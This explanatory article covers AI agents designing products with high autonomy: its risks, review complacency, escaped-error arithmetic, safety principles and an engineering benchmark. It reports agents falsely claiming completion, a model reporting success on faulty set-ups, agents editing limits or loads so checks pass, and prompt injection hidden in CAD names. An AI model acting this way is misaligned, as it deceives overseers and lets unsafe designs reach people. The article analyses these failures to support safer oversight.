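# AI systems that design products with high autonomy: risks and mitigations

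## What high autonomy means in product design

Product development turns a need into a technical product that a factory can make and people can use. Engineers have long used software for parts of this work, mostly drawing and calculation, but made the design decisions themselves. AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, which produce text and code) can now make many of those decisions. They choose shapes and dimensions, run simulations, and revise the design based on the results. A design agent is a system that plans and carries out such work, using tools over many steps. It works with high autonomy when it chooses and executes the design steps itself, while people set the task and accept or reject the result.

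A mistake in a design ends up in every copy of the product, so it matters who makes the decisions and who checks them. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) examined high autonomy in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* when they still considered it distant, but it has since come much closer.

### From a need to a product on sale

The development of a television wall bracket with a swing-out arm, for example, starts with requirements, which are conditions the product must satisfy. An engineer might write down four: the bracket holds a 30 kg television with the arm fully out, 0.4 m from the wall; the end of the arm sags by less than 5 mm; the holes match the bolt pattern on the back of common televisions; and the parts cost less than a set sum.

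The list leaves out latent requirements, which people take for granted and do not write down. For example, the edges should not cut the person who mounts the bracket, a screwdriver should still reach the screws once the television is hanging, and the arm should not break if a child pulls on it. Such requirements can change a design as much as the written ones do. The television alone pulls on the upper wall bolts with about 590 newtons (30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.4 m, divided by the 0.2 m between those bolts and the lower edge on which the plate pivots). A 25 kg child on the end of the arm raises the pull to about 1,080 newtons, but the four written requirements do not include this extra load.

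Next, the team uses sketches and rough calculations to choose a concept, such as one rigid arm or two hinged links, in steel or aluminium. In detailed design, engineers then specify every dimension, hole, bend and weld. They use computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores the exact shape of a part as a three-dimensional model that people and programs can edit.

A finite-element simulation predicts how the bracket would behave before anybody cuts metal. It divides the CAD model into a mesh of small elements and computes how each one deforms under load. Its accuracy depends on how the engineer specifies where the load acts, what holds the part in place and how the material behaves. If the engineer models the whole back plate as fixed to the wall when only four bolts hold it, the results leave out the bending around the bolts, and a weak plate looks strong enough.

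Engineers then do two distinct kinds of checking. Verification is checking that a design meets its stated requirements; NASA's systems engineering handbook describes it as proof that a product conforms to them. To verify the bracket, a technician hangs 30 kg plus some margin from a sample and measures the sag. Validation is checking that a design serves its intended use, including needs the stated requirements left out. To validate the bracket, a few households mount it and use it day to day, and one finds that the arm traps the power cable. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm reduced the difference to two questions, which the textbook excerpt in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

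Verification and validation can both start before the product is finished. A diagram from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, lists separate questions for the requirements, the design and the built system. NASA suggests that a project's success may depend on how often and how diligently the team validates in the early phases, when changing direction is still affordable.

Preparation for manufacture fits the design to a particular factory. Production engineers set the tolerances (how far each dimension may stray), plan the order of bends and welds, and send the drawing back if the bending machine cannot reach a flange. Finally, somebody approves the bracket for sale. The law may regulate how this is done for products that can injure people. The 2014 text of the US Food and Drug Administration's rule for medical devices, for example, required a documented approval with a date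 and a signature (FDA, 2014). Real projects return to earlier stages many times, since a failed test reopens the detailed design and sometimes the requirements.

### How a design agent works

Agents of all kinds repeat a short cycle. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version in which the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about it, acts and updates its memory, until some condition ends the run. The paper adds that errors can accumulate from one round to the next. In design work, the agent reads the task, writes a design file, calls a tool such as CAD software or a finite-element solver, reads the result and revises the file.

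In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The metal deforms most at the bends of the struts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to lower the strain there without making the expanded stent narrower inside, making it shorten more or using more metal.

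The opening message described the part, its load, the limits and about 1,650 values that the agent could change. The agent wrote a short file of new values, and a free check built the shape, applied the rules and reported measures such as metal volume. The agent then submitted up to three designs at once, each with a prediction of its results. A fixed program built each design in CAD, meshed it, simulated it for about two hours and scored it. The agent got back tables of the strain at each bend, which used the same names as the design file, so it could trace a peak in strain to the values that might remove it. It could also analyse the full simulation data with its own code.

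The agent had 15 simulations and used one on the original design. In the first round it tried three ideas. Much longer struts lowered the strain score by 15% but broke the limit on inner width. Shorter struts with wider bends made the score worse. New edge profiles on every bend lowered the score by 24%, and the agent kept that idea and refined it, mostly by changing hundreds of values per design. After 35 hours, it had reached a strain score 32% below the original's. Nobody intervened during the run, and the model calls cost $19.

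A request in ordinary prose needs one more step, because somebody has to turn it into conditions that a program can test. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, used briefs such as one for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle that must survive a rollover. They translated it into numbers:

- main tubes with an outer diameter of exactly 25.4 mm
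- stress in the tubes of at most 246.7 megapascals
- a deflection of at most 25 mm where the driver's helmet sits
- no buckling below 1.5 times the rollover load

The agent could plan load paths and interfaces. It wrote a program to generate the CAD model and could inspect 21 rendered views of the result. It had up to ten attempts to submit a design. After each one, a controller outside the agent ran the finite-element analysis and reported which requirements the design failed and by how much.

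In both studies the agent made the design decisions, people wrote the requirements, and a fixed program did the measuring. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) also take their feedback from established engineering tools, arguing that language models lack the physical comprehension that reliable design needs. As a general claim, this looks dated. In the stent study's pilot sessions, one call to the model with the original design's results produced a fix that lowered the strain score by 7.5%, as the model had predicted. There is still a good case for measuring outside the model, but it rests more on keeping the model from checking its own work than on how much physics the model knows.

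### Alerting, assisting and designing

AI can do different jobs in a design office. It can alert engineers to errors, for example by flagging a hole too close to the edge of a bracket that a person has drawn. It can also assist with a single task. In March 2026, the simulation software maker Ansys introduced an agent that helps engineers divide a part into finite elements, which is tedious manual work. According to LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation*, engineers still had to validate the set-up steps, and by July customers had not deployed such agents widely. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that when AI serves as this sort of tool, people still define the objective, select the key procedures and make the final decisions.

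An AI system can also design the product itself. Göpfert and colleagues define this case as AI systems that "perform the design task and optionally other tasks with high autonomy". They treat it separately because they expect it to affect errors differently from AI that only alerts engineers, which presumably reduces design errors and carries low risks. When AI develops the product, they argue, the outcome depends on the quality of the system and the risks are high. Some of those risks may be unsolvable, such as a mismatch between what people want and what the system pursues.

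*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A company could use the same model to comment on drawings in one department and to produce them unsupervised in another. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, similarly describes a shift from "AI-assisted design to autonomous engineering" in Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

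By December 2026, people were using AI to design complete small products. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reported that two OpenAI employees had GPT-6 Astra work out the requirements, enclosure, circuit board and firmware of a voice-controlled device in under a week, without editing its files themselves. AMD had sent a chip design for manufacture that included circuit changes by an OpenAI model. Synopsys planned to make its long-running design agents generally available by the end of the year, with people still in charge of approvals.

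### When one system also writes the requirements and the tests

The "optionally other tasks" in the definition can include writing the requirements, setting up the simulation and devising the tests.

In an ordinary project to design a wall bracket, the work passes to someone new at each stage. The designer reads the requirements and asks what happens if a child hangs on the arm. The analyst needs to know how the plate meets the wall to set up the simulation, so he asks about the bolts. The technician builds a test rig from the requirements, not the CAD file, so the sample fails if the designer understood the requirements differently. Hardly any of these people are employed to look for mistakes, but they find them because they have to understand someone else's work to do their own.

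Suppose one system does all of this work and misreads a single line. It assumes the 30 kg load acts with the arm folded, 0.1 m from the wall, rather than extended. It therefore calculates a pull on the upper bolts of about 150 newtons, a quarter of the true figure. The system sizes the plate for that pull, simulates that load and writes a test with the arm folded, which the sample passes. The documents are all consistent, and nobody has had a reason to question the arm's position.

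Some industries require a second person to review a design. The 2014 text of the FDA's design rules required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. Such reviewers can still miss errors. FDA training slides describe two studies of product recalls, from the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Both found poor design among the causes, and the later study came years after the rules took effect in 1997. Human review and a single AI system are both imperfect, but the single system loses the chance that a fresh reader will spot an error.

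Starostina and colleagues deliberately did not let the agent write its own simulation set-up. When they had six language models write one for a bar whose best design they already knew, five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that ran but measured something other than what was intended, and it reported success. A stronger model makes this less likely, but it still relies on the results it receives. The researchers replayed part of the stent run with the strain values swapped between bends. Of the 18 bends that Astra predicted would strain most, 14 were among the worst in the false table and only one was among the truly worst. With the real results, it got 12 of 18 right. They ran each version only twice, so they call this a consistent pattern rather than a statistic. Still, an agent that follows false numbers from someone else's table would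 presumably also follow false numbers from its own faulty set-up.

Requirements raise the same difficulty. In early trials on the stent, two of three answers made the part longer, which reduced its shortening as a percentage without improving the design. The researchers noticed and rewrote the limit in absolute terms. Latent requirements are harder to protect because there is no written limit to correct. OpenAI had models design small processor cores from written requirements and scored the cores on speed. The models could omit performance counters and additional instructions that the original cores contain, which OpenAI thinks could explain part of the high scores.

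Vendors are already trying agents on a longer chain of design tasks. *Can an AI Agent Design and Verify a Real Engineering System?* (2026), from the software company JuliaHub, describes giving the company's agent high-level requirements for an electric forklift. The agent supervised a team of other agents and had to derive the subsystem requirements, build and validate the models, and verify the final design. People wrote the top-level requirements and reviewed the work. Reviewers have to check more than whether everything runs. Two MathWorks engineers warn that an agent's models, scripts and tests may all execute successfully and still miss the constraints of the real system (Rouleau and Ghidella, *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*). Göpfert and colleagues would go further and keep task setting, design and validation separate.

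In OpenAI's device project, the model defined the functional requirements itself and the two employees checked its work along the way, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*. Innovation Post lists several faults that emerged as the design moved toward production, which an outside firm handled: some tolerances were wrong, parts of the design could not be made with the available machining, and details needed for assembly were missing.

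## The argument that risk grows with autonomy

The faults in OpenAI's device surfaced before production. Göpfert and colleagues worry about faults that surface later because the people who should have found them had stopped looking closely. Their argument applies a more general argument about autonomy to product design. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy, and that semi-autonomous agents under meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

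### What can go wrong

The most obvious risk is a design error, such as a bracket plate too thin for its load. Göpfert and colleagues group such errors with suboptimal designs, for example a plate that holds but contains twice the steel it needs. They note that product safety rules cover unsafe products but not those that are merely badly designed.

Other risks come from how the system understands the task. It may misread the user's intentions and pursue an unintended objective. Its designs may also drift away from the needs of the people they should benefit, since an agent has no firsthand experience of tasks such as holding a television while standing on a ladder. And the system may consider too narrow a context. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a rain jacket. A designer who thinks only about keeping water out might choose a coating of toxic "forever chemicals", which a person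 who thinks about health and the environment would reject.

Two more risks come from the agent's connections to the outside world. Someone may manipulate it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a component name that it reads. It may also have more freedom to act than its task needs, such as permission to edit the requirements it is supposed to meet.

The social risks would remain even if every design worked. Making design skill easy to obtain also helps people who want to build dangerous things (the dual-use problem), and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for a decision that a system made. A few companies might own the best systems and hold something like a monopoly on inventions, which Göpfert and colleagues consider different in kind from a monopoly on a consumer good. Engineers may lose tasks and enjoy the remaining ones less. Companies that rely on fewer people may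 also become less concerned about whether their projects are ethical, presumably because fewer employees could object. Göpfert and colleagues suggest regulating access to such systems to limit dual use, but question how well that would work.

### Why review may weaken

The argument's central claim is that human oversight weakens as errors become rarer. An engineer who finds a fault in every second drawing reads the next one carefully. After two hundred faultless drawings, she skims the next one and misses a fault that goes into production. A better agent produces longer runs of faultless drawings, so she has less reason to check each one carefully.

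The idea is older than language models. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what a system is doing, and are less able to take over when they have to, as it becomes more autonomous and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes. Endsley's examples include cars and aircraft, where an operator may have seconds to react. A design reviewer can take days, so losing awareness is probably less of a problem in product design than losing the motivation to check. Recent experience does seem to affect how well people oversee coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage was much smaller when a correct result came between the failure and the defect.

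Weaker review can also be a rational response to incentives. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, workers put in less effort as the AI system becomes more accurate, so an employer must weigh the quality of the system against the attention of the staff. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) calculate how much an employer would have to pay to maintain that effort. Suppose a reviewer earns a fixed sum for each correct result. Checking raises her income only when the system has made an error. If errors fall from 5% to 1%, the same checking adds only a fifth as much to her income, and the employer has to pay five times as much per correct result to keep her checking. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

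This extends a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company in this position may rationally delay adoption, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The models fit salaried engineers with a professional reputation less well than pieceworkers who label data, although, according to the same article, professional norms alone may not sustain attention. Yin and colleagues also propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants. In a design office, that might mean altering a few dimensions before review and restoring them afterwards.

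### Counting escaped errors

An escaped error is a design error that passes all review and checks. If an AI system makes N design decisions, gets a share e of them wrong, and review catches a share d of the errors, then

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d).

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same formula for patent applications, court filings and scientific papers. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

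| Case | Decisions (N) | Error rate (e) | Errors made | Detection rate (d) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better system, careless review | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Better system, ten times the work | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 40% | 60 |

In the second case, reviewers miss a much larger share of the errors, yet fewer errors escape. Better design outweighs weaker review whenever N₂ × e₂ × (1 − d₂) is smaller than N₁ × e₁ × (1 − d₁), where 1 marks the old situation and 2 the new one. Rearranged, the condition is

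e₂ / e₁ < (N₁ / N₂) × (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂).

With 1,000 decisions in both cases and detection falling from 80% to 40%, the right-hand side is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The error rate therefore has to fall from 5% to below about 1.7%. With ten times as many decisions, it has to fall below 0.17%.

Weaker review alone can do only limited damage. If review stopped (d₂ = 0) and the design system's error rate were below 1%, fewer than ten errors would escape in 1,000 decisions. Losing a review that catches 80% of errors can cancel at most a fivefold improvement in the design system, while losing one that catches 99% can cancel a hundredfold improvement. Inattentive reviewers are therefore most worrying in industries where people now review very well. Elsewhere, total harm can rise as errors become rarer only if the number of decisions grows or the remaining errors are worse.

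A fall in a reviewer's detection rate does not necessarily mean she is making a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who searches a draft containing at most one important defect. Finding the defect takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a defect that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worth the time only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, if the reviewer knows the true error rate and minimises total time, 0.85% of all drafts will still have a defect after her review, whatever the system's error rate. If 10% of drafts are defective, she checks each for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the defects. If 2% are defective, she catches only 58%, but no more defects escape and she spends about 4 minutes on each draft, eight fewer than before.

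She misses more defects when she trusts the system more than it deserves. If 10% of drafts are defective and she believes the figure is 1%, she checks for less than a minute and lets through defects in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as before. Lijo finds that the 0.85% rate does not stay constant under other assumptions about the search process. The effect of misplaced trust is more robust, because in this model a lower estimate of the error rate never leads to more checking. Lijo also calculates that justifying trust takes 352 checked drafts of the same kind, all free of defects, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold.

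The third row of the table is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that detection stays at 40% when the work increases tenfold. If the reviewers have no extra hours, each decision gets a tenth of the time. With Lijo's search process, detection would then fall to about 5%, and reviewers would miss about 95 of the 100 errors. Naito argues that in high-loss fields, failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls, but he restricts his argument to fields where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can establish that it is correct. Unlike a patent office, a design office can control how much work it releases and can test much of it, although competitors may make this control hard to use.

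The definition of N also matters. An agent that tries fifteen versions of a stent and discards fourteen adds only the remaining one to the total. If the tenfold work consists of ten separate products, each has 6 escaped errors, fewer than the 10 in the old product, but the company now has 60 errors on the market. A buyer cares about the 6 errors in one product, while a safety authority has to deal with all 60.

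The formula leaves out severity. Six escaped errors are worse than ten if the six do, on average, more than 1.7 times as much harm each. That could easily happen, since a quick review is presumably more likely to catch a missing hole than a misunderstood load.

It also leaves out how errors depend on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. The misread television load from the earlier example is a case of both, because the agent uses it for the plate thickness, the simulation and the test. If N, e and d come from the same kind of work, such links need not change the average number of escaped errors, but they change how the errors cluster. An average of six per project may mean about six in every project, or none in nine projects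 and sixty in the tenth.

### The eight principles

Göpfert and colleagues propose eight principles for safer design systems, which either prevent errors or make them easier to catch. The first is that people must control the outer process, meaning which tasks the system gets and what happens to the results. Their reason, that the process would otherwise be out of our control, is close to a restatement of the principle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the more demanding argument that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, and its reasons are more specific. Reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance.

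The second principle, human accountability, gives supervisors a reason to do their job. Göpfert and colleagues expect that people who do not answer for the result will neglect supervision, partly for economic reasons. Lijo's model supports this. A missed defect often harms someone other than the reviewer, and a reviewer who does not bear the consequences has little reason to search for defects. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), which presents an AI system for engineering design, also holds that the engineer who submits a design remains ultimately accountable for it, whatever the system contributed.

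An accountable engineer needs a way to judge the design, so the principle of explainable design requires that she understand the result well enough to assess its safety. This applies to the product the same demand for clarity that explainable AI applies to the model. If she can follow how a bracket carries its load, she can rely on that understanding instead of trusting an opaque system. A transparent design process helps but is not essential. In Lijo's example, halving the average time it takes to find a defect also halves the share of drafts that go out with one. Making the system more accurate would not achieve this until it was good enough to need no checking.

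Designs need to be tested because people's understanding is incomplete and often wrong. Göpfert and colleagues want both theory and tests, since neither catches everything. They would let AI critics and digital test environments support human reviewers, and they expect testing to matter more if people come to understand their technology less well.

Constrained design means defining the task, its requirements and its objectives narrowly, and checking that the system complies. A smaller space of permitted solutions contains fewer possible errors, gives an attacker less to exploit and allows more targeted tests. Constrained design also makes people write down what seems obvious to them, since it may not be obvious to the AI system. Göpfert and colleagues add that a feature with no purpose under the stated objectives deserves suspicion, because it could have a harmful second function.

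Sandboxed systems limit what an agent can reach. They keep the stages of design separate and pass only selected information between them. This should contain an agent that has too much freedom to act, and stop a manipulated agent from passing the manipulation on.

The last two principles concern what people want but have not said. Iterative alignment means that a system should follow human intentions and ask when in doubt. No initial instruction can settle everything, since even people who know each other well sometimes misunderstand each other. Holistic design means developing and judging the product in its full context, as is necessary for the rain jacket. Both principles reduce autonomy, since an agent that asks forty questions to avoid guessing leaves its user with much of the work.

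### Keeping task, design and validation apart

Göpfert and colleagues conclude from these principles that the system that produces a design must have no authority to change the task or to cross-check its own work. Whether a design is acceptable depends on the objectives, the constraints and the validation, so somebody can make an invalid design valid by changing any of these instead of the design.

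Suppose the end of the bracket's arm sags by 7 mm and the limit is 5 mm. The agent can make the arm stiffer, raise the limit to 8 mm, or move the simulated load from 0.4 m to 0.3 m from the wall, which reduces the calculated sag to about 4.4 mm for an arm of uniform thickness. All three changes make the check pass, but only the first improves the bracket. An agent that revises files until the check passes may edit the file that sets the limit or the load because that is the easiest change, without intending to deceive anyone.

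Keeping files separate is not enough if the design itself can carry messages. Göpfert and colleagues point out that a name or an engraving in a CAD model could contain an instruction to the AI system that checks the design. They want the process to block such prompt injections, as well as hidden messages between AI models.

The rule is convincing for permissions. It prevents an agent from changing the requirements it must meet, but it cannot ensure that those requirements are right. In the stent project, the people who set the task had separated that task from the design work, and early designs still exploited their badly worded limit on shortening.

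Separation also does not guarantee independent judgement. If a first check catches 80% of 50 errors, ten remain. A second check that also catches 80% leaves two if its misses are unrelated to those of the first, but all ten remain if it misses the same errors. Two sessions of one model can have separate permissions and still misread a load in the same way, so validation needs a different source of judgement, such as a physical test or a person who has not read the agent's reasoning.

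A strict ban on changing requirements also has a drawback, because designers often discover that a requirement is unreasonable. For example, they may find that a sag of 6 mm would bother nobody and save a third of the steel. The agent should be able to propose such a change and leave the decision to somebody else. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a looser arrangement for chemical plants, in which agents and engineers edit the same files, including the plant's requirements. The system records every change, programs check it, and an engineer decides whether to accept it. Separate sessions handle work that needs independence, such as review. This allows quick revisions across many documents, but it relies on the engineer to notice an altered requirement among the other changes, and that attention may fade.

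### Where the principles conflict

Göpfert and colleagues see no contradiction between constrained design, which requires a narrow task, and holistic design, which requires a wide view. Human engineers also work on narrow tasks, but their common sense and knowledge of the world rule out many bad solutions without anyone having to mention them. Göpfert and colleagues doubt that AI systems have comparable knowledge, so they make engineers responsible for judging the wider context.

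As of late 2026, the claim that AI systems lack knowledge is the weaker part of that argument. A current language model can explain the dangers of forever chemicals when asked, but it is unclear whether it would raise them when the task mentions only protection from rain. A company can reduce the conflict by restricting what the agent may change while telling it a great deal about who will use the product and how. Written constraints will still have gaps. When Schweidtmann planted faults in an ammonia plant design, the automated checks caught the faults their rules covered and missed the rest. Human reviewers have to check whatever the rules leave out, which adds to the work the agent was supposed to reduce.

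Sandboxing conflicts with iteration, because an agent that learns nothing from its failures cannot improve the design. Göpfert and colleagues ask for a balance between the two but do not specify it. The stent study suggests one, in which the agent could read detailed strain results but could not alter the program that produced them.

Even read-only feedback gradually weakens a check. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad designs. If an agent submits ten different bad designs and their results are independent, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Detailed feedback could raise that chance by showing the agent which weaknesses the test overlooks. A final test that the agent has never seen would restore some of the protection, provided its results do not go back to the agent for another round.

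The demand for understandable designs may exclude good ones. The improved stent differed from the original in hundreds of values, and no engineer could give a reason for each. Göpfert and colleagues argue that nobody can sufficiently determine the safety of a design they don't understand, and they call for careful consideration of designs that look unintuitive or are knowingly suboptimal. Applied strictly, this would hold back unusual solutions, which are one of the main reasons to use such a system. It would be reasonable to require that engineers understand the design's loads and failures. For the stent, they would need to know where it deforms most, what happens if a strut breaks, and which tests would reveal the break. How much of this to require should depend on the possible harm, since a strange but well-tested coat hook can be sold even if nobody can explain its design.

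Suspicion of unusual designs also draws reviewers' attention away from ordinary-looking ones. A bracket that an agent has sized for a folded arm looks like any other bracket. If reviewers spend their time on strange designs, they need another way to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a test that hangs the full load from the extended arm.

### The evidence behind the principles

Göpfert and colleagues also map their principles and other measures onto 18 technical and social risks. They mark human accountability as helpful against 15 of the risks, and all eight principles as helpful against design errors. They based these marks on their own judgement and advise caution in using them. The table also swaps two labels from their list of principles, where A1 is iterative alignment and A2 is holistic design.

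They describe their considerations as theoretical and call for empirical research to support or refute them. The most direct test of the central claim would be to follow a design team before and after it adopts an agent, and measure the number of decisions, the error rate and the detection rate on the same kind of product. A falling detection rate alone would not settle whether the claim is true, as the second row of the table shows.

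No published reply seems to address their whole argument. Stiemer, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI-inherent risks in AI-supported industrial development and scientific research*, had already reviewed countermeasures, drawing partly on a project in electronic design automation. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, likewise treat agents as dependent on objectives that people define, on physical models and on validation. Their article came out of a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress, so it adds the views of more engineers but does not measure how often their oversight works.

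## Benchmarks of AI agents in engineering software

Benchmarks are one way to estimate the error rate in the formula for escaped errors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI models and score by the same rules. Nobody uses the finished designs, so agents can fail without harm and researchers can examine every faulty file. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest engineering benchmarks, with 1,301 tasks in 26 professional software programs.

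### How the scoring works

The tasks cover six fields: mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. Most involve a single program. In one, the agent connects a processor to a memory chip in a circuit diagram without disturbing the rest of the circuit. Other tasks require the agent to choose the program, work from a drawing, improve an existing design or carry a design through several programs. In ten tasks, the agent starts on a computer without engineering software and installs what it needs. Depending on the task, the agent either types commands or works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

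For each task, experts set the criteria for a correct result, and AI turned them into a checking program. After the run, this program reopens the agent's files and measures them. It might check that a part's profile matches the required one to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, or that no material remains in a drilled hole. A design can pass even if it differs from the experts' own solution.

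An agent solves a task only if its files pass every check. Design optimization works differently, because the agent has to improve something such as the mass of a part. A design that breaks any constraint scores zero. Where the aim is to improve on a starting design, the others score

quality = (result − starting value) / (reference value − starting value),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose a bracket starts at 400 g and the reference version weighs 300 g. An agent that reaches 325 g scores 0.75, while one that reaches 280 g by leaving out a bolt hole scores zero. The overall score is the average over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

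This all-or-nothing marking measures the share of tasks in which an agent passes every check, whereas the formula for escaped errors uses the error rate per decision. If a task has 20 checks and an agent has an independent 97% chance of passing each, it solves only 54% of such tasks. An agent with a low score may therefore get most details right, although one misplaced hole can still make a part scrap.

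### Scores by type of task

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. The other five (Qwen3.8 Max, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash) scored between 16.7 and 26.3. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the tasks.

Some of the difficulty came from operating the software. Every model did worse with a mouse than with typed commands, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 48.3 to 2.0. A company whose programs accept typed commands can avoid much of this problem.

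On the optimization tasks, the main difficulty was instead satisfying the constraints. Of 231 runs, 169 (73%) scored zero, mostly because the design broke one, and only nine earned full marks. Even a high partial score may not mean the agent improved the design, because some of these tasks score the final design's quality without subtracting the starting design's. On one surface-modelling task, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.804 with a valid surface that was worse than the original, which would have scored 0.880. The agent in the stent study did much better at optimization, but it used a newer model and could check each design against the rules before simulating it.

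The lowest scores came from tasks that span several programs, where only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. Gao and colleagues compared each type of task with single-program tasks in the same software to separate this effect from the difficulty of the programs themselves. Models scored 68% as high as on the single-program tasks when they worked from drawings, 64% when they optimized a design, 30% when they had to choose the software, and 11% when they had to coordinate several programs.

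### False completion

Gao and colleagues analysed 1,506 failed runs. In about 47% of them, the agent ran out of turns. Another 47% or so ended in false completion, meaning the agent reported that it had finished although its files failed the check. Agents reported failure in only 48 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Score | Failures analysed | False completions | Share of its failures | Share of its 306 runs |
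|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 167 | 124 | 74% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 186 | 162 | 87% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 224 | 87 | 39% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 224 | 90 | 40% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 221 | 55 | 25% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 230 | 126 | 55% | 41% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 254 | 68 | 27% | 22% |

The two best models failed less often than the others, but a larger share of their failures looked like successes. These failures add to the review burden because the engineer has to find the fault herself, whereas she knows the work is unfinished when a run stops at the turn limit.

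At least 57% of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports of completion were false. It reported completion in 162 of its 186 analysed failures, and it had at most 120 other runs. Even if it truthfully reported completion in all 120, 162 of its 282 reports would be false. The same calculation gives at least 47% for Claude Opus 5. These tasks are difficult and the marking is strict, so the figures would presumably be lower for routine work. They still suggest that a company should give an agent's own report very little weight when deciding whether to accept a design.

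The faults behind these reports were often simple. Gemini 3.7 Flash designed the lid of a microfluidic device, which moves liquid through fine channels, but cut the channel from the wrong face. This swapped the positions of the cavity and the solid material. GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a hole in a camera mount, above the limit of 0.1. In a third run, an agent gave a mounting hole a role that contradicted the original circuit board, then stated in its final report that the design met all requirements.

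Gao and colleagues attribute false completion to weak self-checking. Agents do check their work, but they may not check it against the requirement. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark for scientific software, describes an agent that ran several checks on its simulation results but never checked whether they had the eight significant figures the task required. The export had dropped some digits, which a check of the file's layout could not reveal.

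Images are also a poor substitute for measurement. When Gao and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol view images of its own work on 60 tasks without a drawing, its score fell from 48.1 to 41.5. The difference is only about four tasks, so it may be due to chance. Images might not help because they can show that a hole exists without showing that it is 0.2 mm too shallow.

### Errors at handoffs between programs

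Gao and colleagues examined four failed runs on tasks that involved several programs and traced two of the failures to handoffs, where one program's output becomes another program's input.

In the first case, the agent had to import a drawing of a ten-finned part into a CAD program and then simulate the part's temperature. The import lost the drawing's scale. The agent noticed the error when it extruded the part, and it corrected the units, but the program then crashed and the error came back with the second import. The model was now too long for its width, and the agent kept trying to mesh it until it reached the 300-turn limit.

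In the second, the agent delivered all 18 required files, including a rendering of the finished assembly, and declared the work complete. The checking program could not read the diameters of the mounting holes because their table had the wrong heading above them. It stopped before measuring any geometry, so the enclosure may have been fine.

The other two failures occurred within one program. In the first, the agent tried to edit some text and deleted everything in the drawing. In the second, it set up a simulation of a part under tension and entered the load as a pressure of 11.111 megapascals, although the task required a force. On the part's 30 × 3 mm end face, this pressure amounts to 1,000 newtons, so the numerical results may well have been right. But if an engineer later widened the face to 40 mm, the same pressure would amount to 1,333 newtons, and nothing in the file would show that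 the load had changed.

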